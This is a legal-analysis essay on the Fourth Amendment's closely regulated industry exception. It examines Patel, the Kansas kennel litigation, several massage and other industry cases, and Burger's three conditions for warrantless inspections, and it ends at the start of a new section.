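Los Angeles required hotel operators to record each guest's name and address, party size, vehicle details, dates of stay, room, price and method of payment. Guests who paid in cash, arrived without a reservation or took a room for less than twelve hours also had to show photographic identification. The operator had to keep the register at or near the reception desk for 90 days and show it to any city police officer who asked. Refusal was a crime punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel operators and a lodging association sued in 2003, and the U.S. Supreme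 Court ruled for them 5–4 in *Patel*.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the majority, assumed that the police searched registers to enforce the record-keeping rule, which discouraged criminals from using hotels, and not to investigate particular crimes. Even so, an officer could arrest an operator on the spot for refusing to hand over the register. Sotomayor imagined a hotel that the police searched ten times a day for three months without finding a violation. Its operator could object only by risking jail. The majority held that operators were entitled to precompliance review.

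She expected this to place little burden on the police, because a review would happen only when an operator objected. An officer could issue an administrative subpoena, which was usually a simple form. An operator who suspected harassment could then ask an administrative law judge to cancel it, and if the police feared tampering, they could guard the register until the hearing. Operators still had to keep the register.

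The city also argued that hotels were closely regulated, so operators had no right to precompliance review. Sotomayor replied that in 45 years the U.S. Supreme Court had identified only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. In her view, nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". She also thought the rules the city cited were too ordinary. Hotels had to hold a licence, but so did every other business in Los Angeles. They also had to collect taxes, post their rates and change the sheets between guests, which she compared to the wage and hour laws that the Court had found insufficient in *Barlow's*. If rules like these were enough, she reasoned, it would be hard to think of a business that did not qualify.

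The city also claimed a centuries-old tradition of searching inns. Sotomayor answered that the old laws mostly required innkeepers to give travellers food, lodging and stabling, which is different from requiring them to admit searchers. Some hotels had once left their registers open for anyone to read, but that was weak evidence that an official could read one against the owner's wishes.

The majority then held that the ordinance would fail the *Burger* test even if hotels were closely regulated. It assumed that the city had a substantial interest in accurate registers. But it found warrantless inspections unnecessary, because the police could get a warrant without telling the hotel, or guard the register during a dispute. The city argued that operators would use any delay to falsify entries, but a government could say the same about any record-keeping law. The ordinance also set no standard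 for which hotels officers should inspect, or when. Los Angeles therefore could not have saved the ordinance just by regulating hotels more heavily.

Justice Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, thought hotels belonged in the category. He considered how long and how thoroughly governments had regulated the trade, and whether other jurisdictions did the same. Massachusetts law in 1788 still let local officers called tithingmen search public houses every Sabbath without a warrant. Modern rules covered even the protective bags around drinking glasses in guest rooms. Municipalities in at least 41 states had register laws like the one in Los Angeles. Scalia observed that requirements for a licence, an inventory and a posted permit had been enough in *Burger*, and that hotels faced far more rules.

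Scalia argued that the Supreme Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries because it chooses to hear so few cases. Since 1970 it had held only one industry to be outside the category, in *Barlow's*. Lower courts, which cannot choose their cases, had meanwhile added pharmacies, massage parlours, commercial fishing, day-care centres, nursing homes, jewellers, barbershops and rabbit dealers. Many of these trades are not dangerous, but Scalia did not think they had to be, because in his view the exception rests on what people expect when they enter a line of work.

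Scalia also rejected the alternative holding. He thought that posting an officer beside a register intruded more on a motel than reading it would, and that a warrant for every spot check might be too costly in a city with more than 2,000 motels. The ordinance let police read one book in a public part of the building, whereas earlier laws had let inspectors into storerooms and mines. He added, correctly, that the mining law would also have permitted ten inspections a day, since it required at least four a year but set no maximum. The mining law did, however, ensure that every mine was inspected, while nothing in the hotel ordinance stopped officers from visiting one motel repeatedly and ignoring the rest.

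The majority's remarks about danger are harder to defend. The Washington Legal Foundation (2015), a free-enterprise legal group, pointed out that junkyards are not inherently dangerous either. States regulate them largely because thieves can dispose of stolen cars there, and criminals can use hotels too. Sotomayor replied that practically any premises can be put to criminal use, and she quoted *Burger* on junkyards as the major market for stolen vehicles and parts. The difference may be that a junkyard can further car theft through its ordinary business of buying and selling parts, whereas a hotel only rents criminals a room. If so, "danger" in *Patel* covers both physical hazards and trades whose normal transactions support a serious crime.

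### Four factors, applied to dog kennels

Scott Johnson trains bird dogs for their owners on the Kansas homestead he shares with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. Kansas requires a licence for any business that is paid to board or train four or more dogs or cats in a week, and accepting the licence counts as consent to inspection. Since 2018, the law has forbidden inspectors to give notice of routine visits. A licensee who does not make the premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival owes $200, and one who refuses an inspection can lose the licence. Johnson and Hoyt sued, but Judge Kathryn Vratil dismissed the case in 2023 because she considered kennels "pervasively regulated", and noted that Johnson had known this for more than 22 years, according to Courthouse News.

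In June 2024 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kansas and neighbouring states, revived the Fourth Amendment claims. Writing for the court, Hartz drew four factors from *Patel* and the cases before it:

- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry;
- how extensive and intrusive the regulations are;
- whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes;
- whether the industry would threaten the public welfare if left unregulated.

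After holding a trial in May 2025, Vratil reached the opposite of her earlier conclusion. Her second opinion, available as the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025), addresses each factor in turn.

Kansas had allowed warrantless inspections of boarding kennels since 1991. Judge Hartz gave those 33 years no particular weight compared with the 140 years of junk-shop inspections in *Burger* and liquor laws older than the Fourth Amendment. A new industry can count as closely regulated without a long history of regulation if it poses serious new dangers, as Justice Marshall had said of nuclear power in *Dewey*. The state therefore told Judge Vratil that kennels were an emerging industry. It could show that the number of licensed boarding and training kennels had risen from 189 in March 2022 to 214 in September 2024, which the inspection programme's director attributed to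 people increasingly treating their pets like children. Vratil answered that the industry had to be new in 1991, when the state began to regulate it, and nobody had shown that it was.

The state had a stronger argument on the extent of its regulations, which cover housing, cleaning, pest control, food, water, exercise, tethering and veterinary care. They apply to a small group of businesses, unlike the general rules that Los Angeles had cited. But Hartz did not think extensive regulation was enough. He asked whether the rules gave kennel owners clear notice that an inspector could arrive unannounced and without a warrant, and a rule about the floor space for each dog does not obviously do that. He also declined to count the inspection clause itself, except to note that it was fairly recent.

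The Tenth Circuit compared jurisdictions by surveying the statutes of all fifty states. It found 34 with laws on pet businesses and 20 that regulated boarding or training kennels. Only nine of those 20 let officials make routine inspections of such kennels without notice or a warrant, and one of the nine, Arizona, exempted kennels that train hunting dogs. The federal Animal Welfare Act had never applied to boarding or training kennels. Less than a fifth of the states thus permit the kind of inspection that Johnson was challenging, although about two-thirds regulate pet businesses. Hartz relied on the smaller figure because he wanted to know what a kennel owner had reason to expect.

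Kansas conceded that boarding and training dogs is not inherently dangerous, but argued that without regulation animals would suffer neglect and spread disease. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center text, Vratil found that the state's inspectors did not test or diagnose animals, that a veterinarian already had to inspect each kennel every year, and that the dogs' owners had good reason to hold kennels to account. When Kansas was considering regulating boarding kennels, its own attorney general's office and livestock commissioner had opposed the idea, saying that nobody had shown a need. Vratil thought that concerns as general as the state's could make almost any industry count as closely regulated.

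Only the extent of the regulations favoured the state, and Vratil held that boarding and training kennels were not a closely regulated industry. She also found that the state would have failed the *Burger* test anyway, because it had shown neither a substantial interest in regulating these kennels nor a need for warrantless surprise inspections. Her injunction permanently bars the state from routinely conducting such inspections and from making licence renewal depend on consent to them. Kansas may still inspect a kennel before it is first licensed, after a complaint, or with an administrative warrant, and may continue surprise visits to breeders and pet shops. The state's agriculture department said it respected the decision and was complying with the injunction, according to AgWeb's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*.

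Vratil's two opinions concerned the same kennel and the same regulations. In 2023 she relied on how long governments had regulated kennels and on what Johnson knew about that regulation. In her second opinion, applying the factors, she also had to consider what other states did and what harm kennels might cause, and the state had weak answers on both points.

### How broadly to define the industry

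A court has to define the industry before it can apply the factors. In *Johnson*, the state wanted to treat all businesses that house animals as one industry, while Johnson wanted a category for the training and handling of hunting dogs. Judge Hartz settled on boarding and training kennels, partly because Kansas licenses them separately and partly because their customers own the animals. Customers who find their dogs starved will take their business elsewhere, a check that is missing for a breeder's puppies because no customer owns them yet.

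An unusual business can still belong to a closely regulated industry. Hartz gave the example of *Calzone v. Olson* (2019), in which a Missouri rancher objected to roadside inspections of commercial vehicles. He used his dump truck only for his own ranch and was exempt from most trucking regulations. The Eighth Circuit held that he was still in the trucking industry because rules on weight, size, licensing and safety applied to him. It also reasoned that an overweight truck damages a road whatever it is used for. Similarly, the stone-quarry company in *Dewey* had lost because it could not show that the government had less reason to inspect quarries than other mines.

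The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), where a federal rule required charter boats to carry devices that transmitted their location. The government argued that the fishing industry was closely regulated, but the court held that the relevant industry was charter-boat fishing, because federal law treated charter and commercial fishing differently and charter boats accounted for a tiny share of all fishing. Evidence that the commercial fleet might exhaust fish stocks therefore proved little about charter boats. Hartz concluded from these cases that a business can ask a court to consider its part of an industry separately if that part differs in ways relevant to inspections.

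A broad definition of the industry usually helps the government, because it can then rely on the oldest regulations and the worst hazards anywhere in that industry, whereas under a narrow definition it must justify inspecting the particular businesses before the court.

### Massage, adult film, funerals and medicine

Length of regulation had been enough in California, though it counted for little in Kansas. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (Owens, 2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that California's massage industry was closely regulated and affirmed the dismissal of a suit over warrantless searches of a massage business. The city had revoked the owner's permit for multiple violations, although nobody had brought criminal charges, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The court relied on more than 30 years of close regulation, according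 to *no search warrant needed for massage establishments*, a summary by the law firm Greg Hill & Associates.

Part of the explanation is the Ninth Circuit's test. In a passage reproduced by Alexi, the court used the language of *Dewey* and asked whether an owner "cannot help but be aware" of periodic inspections. A judge can answer that by reading one state's rules, without checking how many other states have adopted them. The alleged harm was also much more serious than the neglect of dogs. The city wanted to curb prostitution and human trafficking, which the court called a substantial interest. Hartz noted that the court did not discuss how regulating massage businesses would help.

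The Ninth Circuit has since extended the ruling to Montana. In *Vondra v. City of Billings* (2025), it described the state's regulation of massage therapy as "pervasive and long-lasting" and cited the similar history in *Killgore*. Billings adopted the ordinance only in 2021, when it was trying to close parlours that served as fronts for illegal sex work. Courthouse News reported that the court let the city inspect therapists' commercial premises but not their homes. In the kennel case, by contrast, Hartz refused to exempt homes as such, because other courts had upheld warrantless inspections of a day-care provider's residence and a gun dealer's house.

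In *Free Speech Coalition v. Attorney General* (2016), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that the inspection provisions of a federal record-keeping law for producers of sexually explicit images were unconstitutional on their face. The law requires producers to keep records of performers' ages so that officials can check that none is a child. Producers had to make the records available for at least 20 hours a week, without knowing when an inspector might come, and faced prosecution if they did not. According to the opinion, published by Justia, the government had run no inspection programme since 2008, but producers still had to arrange their weeks around a possible inspection. The producers accepted that the government had a compelling interest in protecting children from exploitation, but the government lost mainly because the industry had neither a long history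 of regulation nor pervasive regulation, according to a case note, *CA3* (2016).

Two years earlier, in *Heffner v. Murphy* (2014), the same court held that funeral homes in Pennsylvania were closely regulated and upheld warrantless inspections of them. The two industries differed more clearly in how they were regulated than in how much danger they posed. Pennsylvania had long licensed and supervised funeral directors, whereas the government's main rule for film producers was the record-keeping law whose inspections they were challenging. *Heffner* was also decided before *Patel*, when judges had less reason to ask whether an industry threatened the public.

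Medicine is the hardest case to explain if the amount of regulation decides whether an industry is closely regulated. In *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), investigators for the Texas Medical Board went to a doctor's office with a subpoena for immediate access to patients' records. The Fifth Circuit held that medicine was not closely regulated, although doctors need licences and work under detailed rules. The investigators were still not liable for damages, because the law had not been clear enough at the time. Doctors are surely more heavily regulated than masseurs, and they can do more harm. But patients expect doctors to keep their files confidential, and extensive rules about medical practice don't amount to notice that an official may walk in and read those files.

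### Whether the industry has to be dangerous

Before *Patel*, judges and commentators generally assumed that an industry's danger did not affect whether it counted as closely regulated, according to Wayne LaFave's treatise on searches, which Hartz quotes. Scalia took the same position in his *Patel* dissent. The appeals courts have divided since *Patel*. Hartz reads decisions of the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits as treating danger as one factor among several, and he followed them. The Eighth Circuit seems to require danger, since in the dump-truck case it described a closely regulated industry as one "whose operation poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

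The text of *Patel* fits the first reading slightly better. If danger were a requirement, the majority could have stopped after finding that hotels posed no inherent risk. It went on to examine the rules and the history, and said that history is relevant. But Sotomayor also wrote that simply listing the four recognised industries refuted the city's argument, and the only feature of them she pointed to was the risk they posed. A lower court could reasonably conclude that a harmless trade will not qualify, however many rules govern it.

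Hartz connected danger to the older idea of expectation, reasoning that people who do dangerous work should expect the government to watch them. On that view, the lack of danger weighed against treating hotels and kennels as closely regulated, while a grave new hazard could qualify an industry with no history of regulation. The disagreement between the appeals courts therefore matters most for trades that are heavily regulated but fairly safe, such as barbershops, because a judge would reach the other factors for a plainly hazardous trade under either approach. The adult-film decision suggests that serious harm is not enough on its own, at least where regulation is thin.

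### Whether regulation can justify itself

The Fourth Amendment limits legislatures as well as inspectors, so a business's protection cannot depend entirely on whether a legislature has announced that inspectors will come. Suppose a state wanted to avoid applying for warrants and wrote a separate code for every trade, including florists, bakers and bookshops. Each code would require a licence, daily sales records and a certificate in the window, and would let inspectors enter at any time during business hours. Every shop owner would then know to expect inspections. If that knowledge were enough to remove the protection, the legislature could abolish the warrant rule for every shop in the state just by passing these codes.

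Under *Patel*, the government cannot make an industry closely regulated merely by enacting the inspection requirement being challenged. Sotomayor remarked that Los Angeles "wisely refrains" from arguing that the register ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. Hartz took this to mean that a court must disregard the challenged inspection clause when deciding whether an industry is closely regulated, since otherwise the clause would justify itself. He quoted the Third Circuit's doubt, in the adult-film case, that the government can create a reduced expectation of privacy "by simply mandating those inspections", particularly in an industry that existed long before the rule.

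The florists' code would still contain the licence, the sales record and the certificate. These look rather like the rules in *Burger*, and a court could not dismiss them as general rules for all businesses because they apply only to florists. Comparing the code with other states' laws would show that it was unusual if one legislature acted alone, but not if most states copied it. The comparison may also be a weak check on Congress. Hartz wrote that an industry is more likely to qualify if "the federal government or the great majority of States" has a similar inspection regime, so a single federal law could help an industry qualify as much as dozens of state laws would. If that federal law were the one being challenged, a court would have to decide whether to count it.

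The history factor delays the scheme but does not prevent it, because the factor counts past warrantless inspections. A new inspection clause cannot justify the inspections it authorizes, but years of inspections under it may later help to justify them. A 33-year history was too short in the kennel case, but a history of about the same length helped bring massage businesses into the category in California.

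Danger is the check that a legislature controls least, because regulating an industry does not make it dangerous. This is a good reason to give danger considerable weight, and perhaps to require it. But it constrains legislatures only if judges ask for evidence. If judges defer as readily as Marshall did about quarries in *Dewey*, a legislature can meet the test by declaring an industry dangerous and regulating it. Hartz and Vratil were stricter and wanted facts showing that boarding and training kennels, in particular, contributed to a real problem.

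Critics say lower courts have let the category grow far beyond what the Supreme Court approved. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Killgore v. City of South El Monte* urged the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the massage case, arguing that the panel's reading would strip "large swaths of the modern economy" of core Fourth Amendment protections. AgWeb's *Property Owner Fights Government's Warrantless Search Power* quotes a supporter of Johnson who says governments' use of the exception began to increase in the mid-1980s and then exploded, and that the exception has become a "blank check".

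Neither complaint is backed by a count of cases. Scalia compiled the best-known list to defend a broad category. It names eight trades, twice as many as the Supreme Court had recognised. Six of the eight decisions predate *Burger* (1987), so much of the growth came before the modern test. The list also omits cases in which courts refused to add a trade, so it cannot show how often governments succeed. Since *Patel*, film producers, doctors, charter-boat operators and kennel owners have won on this point, and massage businesses have lost. The Kansas ruling may encourage other challenges, but it is a trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts. Johnson's lawyer, Sam MacRoberts, went further, telling AgWeb that it would affect every warrantless inspection regime in state and federal law.

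The first argument for giving legislatures discretion is that hazards change faster than constitutional doctrine. Traffickers may move into motels or massage parlours within a few years. A legislature can hold hearings, compare trades and revise rules that fail, while a judge sees only one business, often one with a clean record. Scalia added that more than a hundred cities and counties had concluded that registers were useful only if police could check them, and that courts should ask whether a search is reasonable, not whether it is the least intrusive option. He would have left courts to judge abusive inspections case by case.

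That approach gives inspectors useful freedom, but a motel keeper who thinks an officer has come to harass him must either hand over the register and sue afterwards or refuse and risk arrest. The *Patel* majority was unwilling to leave most businesses with that choice, so it kept the category small.

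## The three conditions a warrantless inspection programme must meet

Even in a closely regulated industry, a law authorising warrantless inspections must meet the three conditions the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *New York v. Burger* (1987). The Court found that a short New York statute about junkyards met all three, so the case also shows how little each condition can require.

### The Brooklyn junkyard

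Joseph Burger dismantled cars and sold the parts from an open lot in Brooklyn, surrounded by a high metal fence. At about noon on November 17, 1982, Officer Joseph Vega and four other plainclothes officers from the police department's Auto Crimes Division came in to inspect it. The division carried out five to ten such inspections a day. The officers asked for Burger's licence and his "police book", the record dismantlers had to keep of the vehicles and parts they acquired and disposed of. He said he had neither.

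The officers announced that they would inspect the yard, and Burger did not object. They copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, checked them on a police computer and found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. Burger also had a wheelchair and a walker from a stolen vehicle. The officers arrested him, and he faced five counts of possessing stolen property and one of operating as an unregistered dismantler.

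New York had made dismantlers register and keep records since 1973, and added the inspection clause in 1979. The clause required a dismantler to produce his records whenever a police officer or an agent of the Department of Motor Vehicles asked during "his regular and usual business hours". The officer could examine the records and any vehicles or parts on the premises that the record-keeping rules covered. A dismantler who failed to produce the records or refused an inspection committed a misdemeanour. It was unclear why the officers had picked Burger's yard that day, though they apparently worked from a list of junkyards compiled by detectives.

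The trial court refused Burger's request to exclude the evidence, and he lost his first appeal. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, then ruled for him because it thought the inspections served only to find evidence of crime. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that objection and reversed the decision, six to three, in an opinion by Justice Blackmun. Justice Brennan dissented, joined by Justice Marshall and, except on the question of criminal evidence, by Justice O'Connor. Blackmun had taken the second and third conditions from Marshall's opinion in *Dewey*, the quarry case, but Marshall disagreed with how the majority applied them.

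Blackmun reasoned that when a business is closely regulated, its owner has a weaker privacy interest and the government has a stronger interest in supervising it. A search without a warrant or probable cause may therefore be reasonable if it meets the three conditions.

### A substantial interest

The first condition is that the regulatory scheme the inspections enforce must serve a "substantial" government interest. Blackmun took his examples from the earlier cases: improving health and safety in mines, preventing violent crime, and protecting liquor taxes from fraud, so the interest can be financial.

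For junkyards, he relied on the rise in car theft and the association between car theft and the trade. To show the rise, he mainly cited the governor's message approving the inspection clause. New Yorkers had reported more than 130,000 cars stolen in 1976, with losses of over $225 million, and the state's premiums for comprehensive motor insurance were significantly above the national average.

Under the second condition, Blackmun cited sources that linked junkyards to car theft. A treatise and an encyclopedia described the importance of people who buy stolen goods, including a claim that such buyers inspire at least 95 per cent of theft in America. He also cited a memorandum from the lawyer for the state's consumer protection board, which reported a belief, rather than a finding, that a major source of stolen vehicles and parts "may involve" vehicles passing through junk dealers' hands.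 This material was enough because he asked only whether the state "rationally may believe" that regulating junkyards would reduce car theft.

Five years later, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered the same inspection clause again, this time under the state constitution, which can give people more protection than the federal one. Police had picked out auto parts at random in the yard of another dismantler, George Keta, and found that two came from stolen cars. In his appeal, which was decided together with *People v Scott* (1992), the court declined by four votes to three to follow *Burger*.

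Judge Titone, writing for the majority in Keta's case, argued that the first two conditions could hardly ever restrain a government fighting crime, because its interest in law enforcement is substantial "by definition" and unannounced searches always help to detect offences. Figures on the growth of car theft didn't persuade him, because illegal guns and crack cocaine were also spreading, yet few people would say that this justified routine searches of pedestrians. He also recalled that the writs of assistance, general warrants that let colonial customs officers search almost anywhere, were a response to a wave of smuggling that had caused heavy losses.

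Brennan proposed a higher standard in his *Burger* dissent. He would have required a warrant unless the inspections furthered an "urgent" interest, the word Justice White used in *Biswell*, the gun-dealer case. This standard would probably have made little difference to Burger, because a state whose residents were losing $225 million a year to car thieves could plausibly call the problem urgent.

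Titone was right that a court will rarely reject the government's interest if it considers only how serious the harm is. The condition is harder to meet if the court also asks how much the regulated trade contributes to that harm. Kansas lost on that point in the kennel case because it had not shown that boarding and training kennels had a problem that called for state inspection. A scheme can therefore fail the first condition, but only if the judge requires better evidence than a memorandum about what officials believe.

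### Necessity, and the argument from surprise

The second condition is that warrantless inspections must be "necessary to further [the] regulatory scheme". To meet it, a government must show that it needs to inspect the business, perhaps because the owner's records would not reveal violations, and that it needs to do so without a warrant.

New York had a good case for inspecting junkyards. Blackmun reasoned that theft becomes less profitable if thieves have nowhere to sell, and that junkyards were the major market for stolen vehicles and parts. A dishonest dealer is unlikely to write a stolen engine in his police book, so someone has to compare the book with the stock. According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, *New York, Petitioner, Vs. Joseph Burger* (1987), the state first tried registration and record-keeping without inspecting the stock. Elizabeth Holtzman, the Brooklyn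 district attorney, told the justices that the legislature added stock inspections six years later to make the other rules work.

To explain why the officers should not need a warrant, Blackmun relied on surprise. His argument, which he took largely from *Biswell*, can be set out in five steps:

1. Stolen cars and parts often pass quickly through a junkyard.
2. A dishonest owner who expects an inspection will get rid of them or hide them.
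3. Inspections must therefore be unannounced and frequent.
4. Having to obtain warrants would interfere with unannounced and frequent inspections.
5. Officers must therefore be free to inspect without a warrant.

The first three steps are plausible. An owner can move a stolen gearbox in an afternoon, but he can't easily hide a missing fire escape. The fourth step is weak because a magistrate can issue a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without notifying the owner or hearing his side, so the owner learns of it when the inspector arrives. Brennan made this point in a footnote, adding that surprise is usually essential in criminal cases too. Police regularly surprise drug dealers with warrants, even though drugs are much easier to dispose of than a gearbox.

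The U.S. Supreme Court had already raised this objection to the government's surprise argument in *Barlow's*, the workplace-safety case. The workplace-safety agency had instructed inspectors in its 1972 manual to get a warrant before the first visit if they expected an employer to refuse entry, although it had dropped the instruction by late 1977. Justice Stewart repeated the objection in his *Dewey* dissent and called the majority's fear of advance notice "groundless".

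The speed of the stolen-parts trade is a reason to inspect yards often, but it does not make a warrant impractical for routine inspections either. If police suspect that a particular stolen car is in a yard, an hour's delay may let it disappear. But the officers who visited Burger had no particular car in mind. If they had spent a day getting a warrant without his knowledge, a random check the next day would have been just as informative.

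Frequent inspections make warrants more burdensome, and this is the better argument for doing without them. At five to ten inspections a day over 250 working days, the Auto Crimes Division would need roughly 1,250 to 2,500 warrants a year if it obtained one for every visit. White had dismissed a similar concern in *Barlow's* because he expected few owners to insist on a warrant. Brennan did not dispute that New York might want frequent inspections, but he answered that the statute or a regulator should then tell the industry to expect them.

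A justice asked Holtzman what would be difficult about getting an administrative warrant. She first answered that New York had no procedure for issuing one, then added that *Biswell* made a warrant unnecessary anyway. The missing procedure explains why the officers came without a warrant, but the legislature could have created such a procedure. Holtzman was also asked whether most other states with similar junkyard laws provided for administrative warrants, and she did not know. If many did, their experience would have been useful evidence about whether warrants interfered with inspections.

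Blackmun did not address *ex parte* warrants. He wrote that he saw "no difference" between the junkyard inspections and those in *Biswell* and *Dewey*, and quoted White's statement that a warrant requirement could easily frustrate inspections. In *Dewey*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court had deferred to a finding by Congress. Blackmun cited no comparable finding by the New York legislature, so he deferred to a judgment that the state had not shown its lawmakers had made.

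In the passage he quoted from *Biswell*, White also argues that a flexible warrant would hardly protect the owner. This argument does not depend on surprise. On this view, there is little point in requiring warrants even if officers could get them. That is persuasive only if the statute already protects the owner in other ways. Otherwise, even a flexible warrant might help the owner, because an officer would at least have to tell a magistrate why he had chosen this yard.

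Necessity has become harder to prove since *Burger*. In its fallback holding in *Patel*, the majority found that police did not need to search hotel registers without a warrant, partly because they could obtain *ex parte* warrants. Brennan had also suggested that some of the five officers could stay at Burger's yard while the others went for a warrant, as the *Patel* majority later suggested police could guard a register. The two rulings are hard to reconcile on this point, because officers who arrived unannounced with a warrant could find either a register or stolen parts, even though cars and parts leave a junkyard in the ordinary course of business and a register stays at the desk.

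### A substitute for a warrant

Under the third condition, the inspection programme must be applied with enough certainty and regularity to be a "constitutionally adequate substitute for a warrant". Blackmun wrote that the statute must perform two functions of a warrant by notifying the owner that the search is lawful and has a properly defined scope, and by limiting the inspecting officers' discretion.

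For the first function, Blackmun used Marshall's standard from *Dewey*, under which an owner "cannot help but be aware" of periodic inspections for specific purposes. He found that the New York law met this standard because dismantlers could tell from it that officers would inspect regularly, what they could examine, how to comply and who could carry out the inspections.

The second function requires careful limits on the time, place and scope of an inspection. Blackmun found all three limits. Officers could inspect only during business hours, and only at dismantlers and related businesses. They could examine only the records and the vehicles and parts that the record-keeping rules covered.

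Brennan objected that the statute did not provide for regular inspections, and the text supports him. The clause applied "upon request" of an officer, who might never make one. In the passage the Court quoted, "regular" describes the dismantler's business hours, not the inspections. A dismantler could therefore know that officers had the power to inspect him but not whether they would come every week or once in ten years.

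Blackmun also wrote that dismantlers knew the inspections were not "discretionary acts by a government official", because a statute authorised them. He cited Justice Stevens's dissent in *Barlow's*, which he had joined nine years earlier. But a statute also authorised the workplace inspections in *Barlow's*, and the majority there still held that inspectors had too much discretion. An owner who knows that a statute authorises inspections still may not know why an officer chose his yard rather than his neighbour's.

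The U.S. Supreme Court also used Marshall's formula to decide whether junkyards were closely regulated. The American Civil Liberties Union had argued that New York had too few rules for them to qualify. Blackmun replied in a footnote that the number of pages of rules did not settle the matter, and asked again whether an owner could not help but be aware of periodic inspections. An owner's awareness of inspections therefore helped to show both that the industry was closely regulated and that the statute was an adequate substitute for a warrant. *Patel* has made it harder to defend using the same fact for both, because it suggests that the challenged inspection clause cannot help to make an industry closely regulated.

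Brennan denied that vehicle dismantling was a closely regulated industry. New York City had similar or stricter rules for such businesses as bowling alleys, coffeehouses, laundries, locksmiths and sightseeing guides. The dismantling law set no standards for the condition of a yard, its equipment or how the owner ran it. The lack of standards also mattered for the third condition, because detailed standards give an inspector a definite list of things to check. A mine inspector could compare a mine with published safety rules, but an officer at a junkyard had few rules to enforce beyond those on registration and records. Brennan thought the wheelchair and walker showed how loosely the officers had understood their task, since neither was a vehicle or part of one. The majority declined to decide whether examining them had gone beyond the statute.

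### Why the law passed without a fixed number of inspections

Burger argued that the statute was invalid because it did not limit how often officers could search a business. A justice at the hearing apparently believed that the law allowed no more than six searches in six months, but Holtzman said there was no maximum. Blackmun wrote that the lack of a limit was a factor but did not decide the case, so long as the statute as a whole adequately restrained the officers. He added that the Court had previously approved inspection laws that set no fixed number of visits, and that some schemes need frequent visits to work.

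*Biswell* strongly supported Blackmun. The gun law in that case did not say how often officials would inspect or how they would choose dealers, and Blackmun called the two cases "indistinguishable" on the adequacy of the statutory procedures. But in *Biswell* the U.S. Supreme Court had mentioned a yearly notice to gun dealers. Blackmun mentioned nothing similar for dismantlers, who could learn the rules only from the law itself or from an inspecting officer.

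Brennan was concerned that the New York law set neither a minimum nor a maximum number of inspections. The mining law required a visit to every mine each year, which made it less likely that inspectors would single one out. The New York law had no such requirement. An officer who had quarrelled with one dismantler and was friendly with another could inspect the first yard every Monday morning and never visit the second. If he came during business hours and looked only at records and car parts, he would be within every limit on Blackmun's list.

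Brennan thought the lack of rules for choosing yards was exactly what had been wrong with the workplace-safety law in *Barlow's*. The state could not explain why officers had gone to Burger's. At the hearing, O'Connor asked about limits on the officers' discretion and said she was not sure the state statute contained many. Holtzman was also asked whether anybody was in charge of the scheme, perhaps an "administrator of chop shops". Holtzman answered that motor-vehicle officials and police enforced it, as consumer-affairs staff had sometimes done, but that the record did not fully explain how it was run.

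Blackmun never really answered the complaint about selection. The best defence of his conclusion is that the law confined officers to one small group of businesses and a short list of things to examine, which left them far fewer choices than a workplace inspector had under the law in *Barlow's*. These limits reasonably protected the public, most of whom the law did not affect, but did little for a dismantler who thought officers had picked him out unfairly.

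The New York Court of Appeals held that the law set no minimum or maximum number of searches and no guidelines for choosing targets, and that restricting searches to business hours was "plainly insufficient". The court would have accepted junkyard inspections under an administrative warrant, or under a law with enough certainty and regularity to replace one, if they were part of a comprehensive regulatory programme unrelated to criminal enforcement.

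A legislature can therefore leave out a timetable and still satisfy *Burger*, but doing so is risky. In its alternative holding in *Patel*, the Court faulted Los Angeles for giving police no standard for choosing hotels, and the junkyard law in *Burger* had no such standard either. A timetable or a neutral method of selection would remove the doubt with little loss of surprise, because a rule can require four visits a year without revealing the dates.

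### The conditions applied to four industries

Blackmun drew his test from earlier cases, so the first three rows of this table apply it retroactively. In the liquor case, *Colonnade*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the long history of inspection and did not separately ask whether agents needed to work without warrants.

| Industry and case | Substantial interest | Reason for inspecting without a warrant | Substitute for a warrant | Result |
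|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquor, *Colonnade* (1970) | Protecting tax revenue from fraud | No separate reason; the Court relied on history | Entry during business hours to inspect records and liquor; a $500 penalty for refusal | Congress could authorise inspections, but had not authorised agents to break the lock |
| Guns, *Biswell* (1972) | Preventing violent crime and helping states control the gun trade | Dealers could hide violations, so visits had to be unannounced and perhaps frequent | Business hours; records, guns and ammunition; yearly notice of the rules; no set frequency | Valid |
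| Mines, *Dewey* (1981) | Protecting miners' health and safety | Operators could easily conceal hazards if warned | At least two or four visits a year, depending on the mine; published standards; a court hearing if the operator refused entry | Valid |
| Junkyards, *Burger* (1987) | Reducing car theft | Stolen cars and parts moved quickly, so visits had to be unannounced and frequent | Business hours; records and the vehicles and parts they covered; no set frequency | Valid |

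## Limits on inspectors' discretion, on scope and on criminal purpose

The junkyard law in *Burger* limited the time, place and scope of inspections in a single sentence. Lower courts have since had to decide which limits a legislature may leave out, and what an owner can do when inspectors ignore the limits in the statute. If a statute limits inspectors too loosely, an inspection under it is unlawful even when they behave well. Otherwise, the owner has to show that the inspectors did more than the statute allowed.

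Most of these decisions come from suits for damages, so they settle less than they seem to. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless earlier decisions had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. A court can therefore find a violation and still rule for the official, or rule for the official without deciding whether a violation occurred. Judges also tend to consider immunity before trial, when they assume that the owner's account of events is true.

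### Whom inspectors choose, and how often

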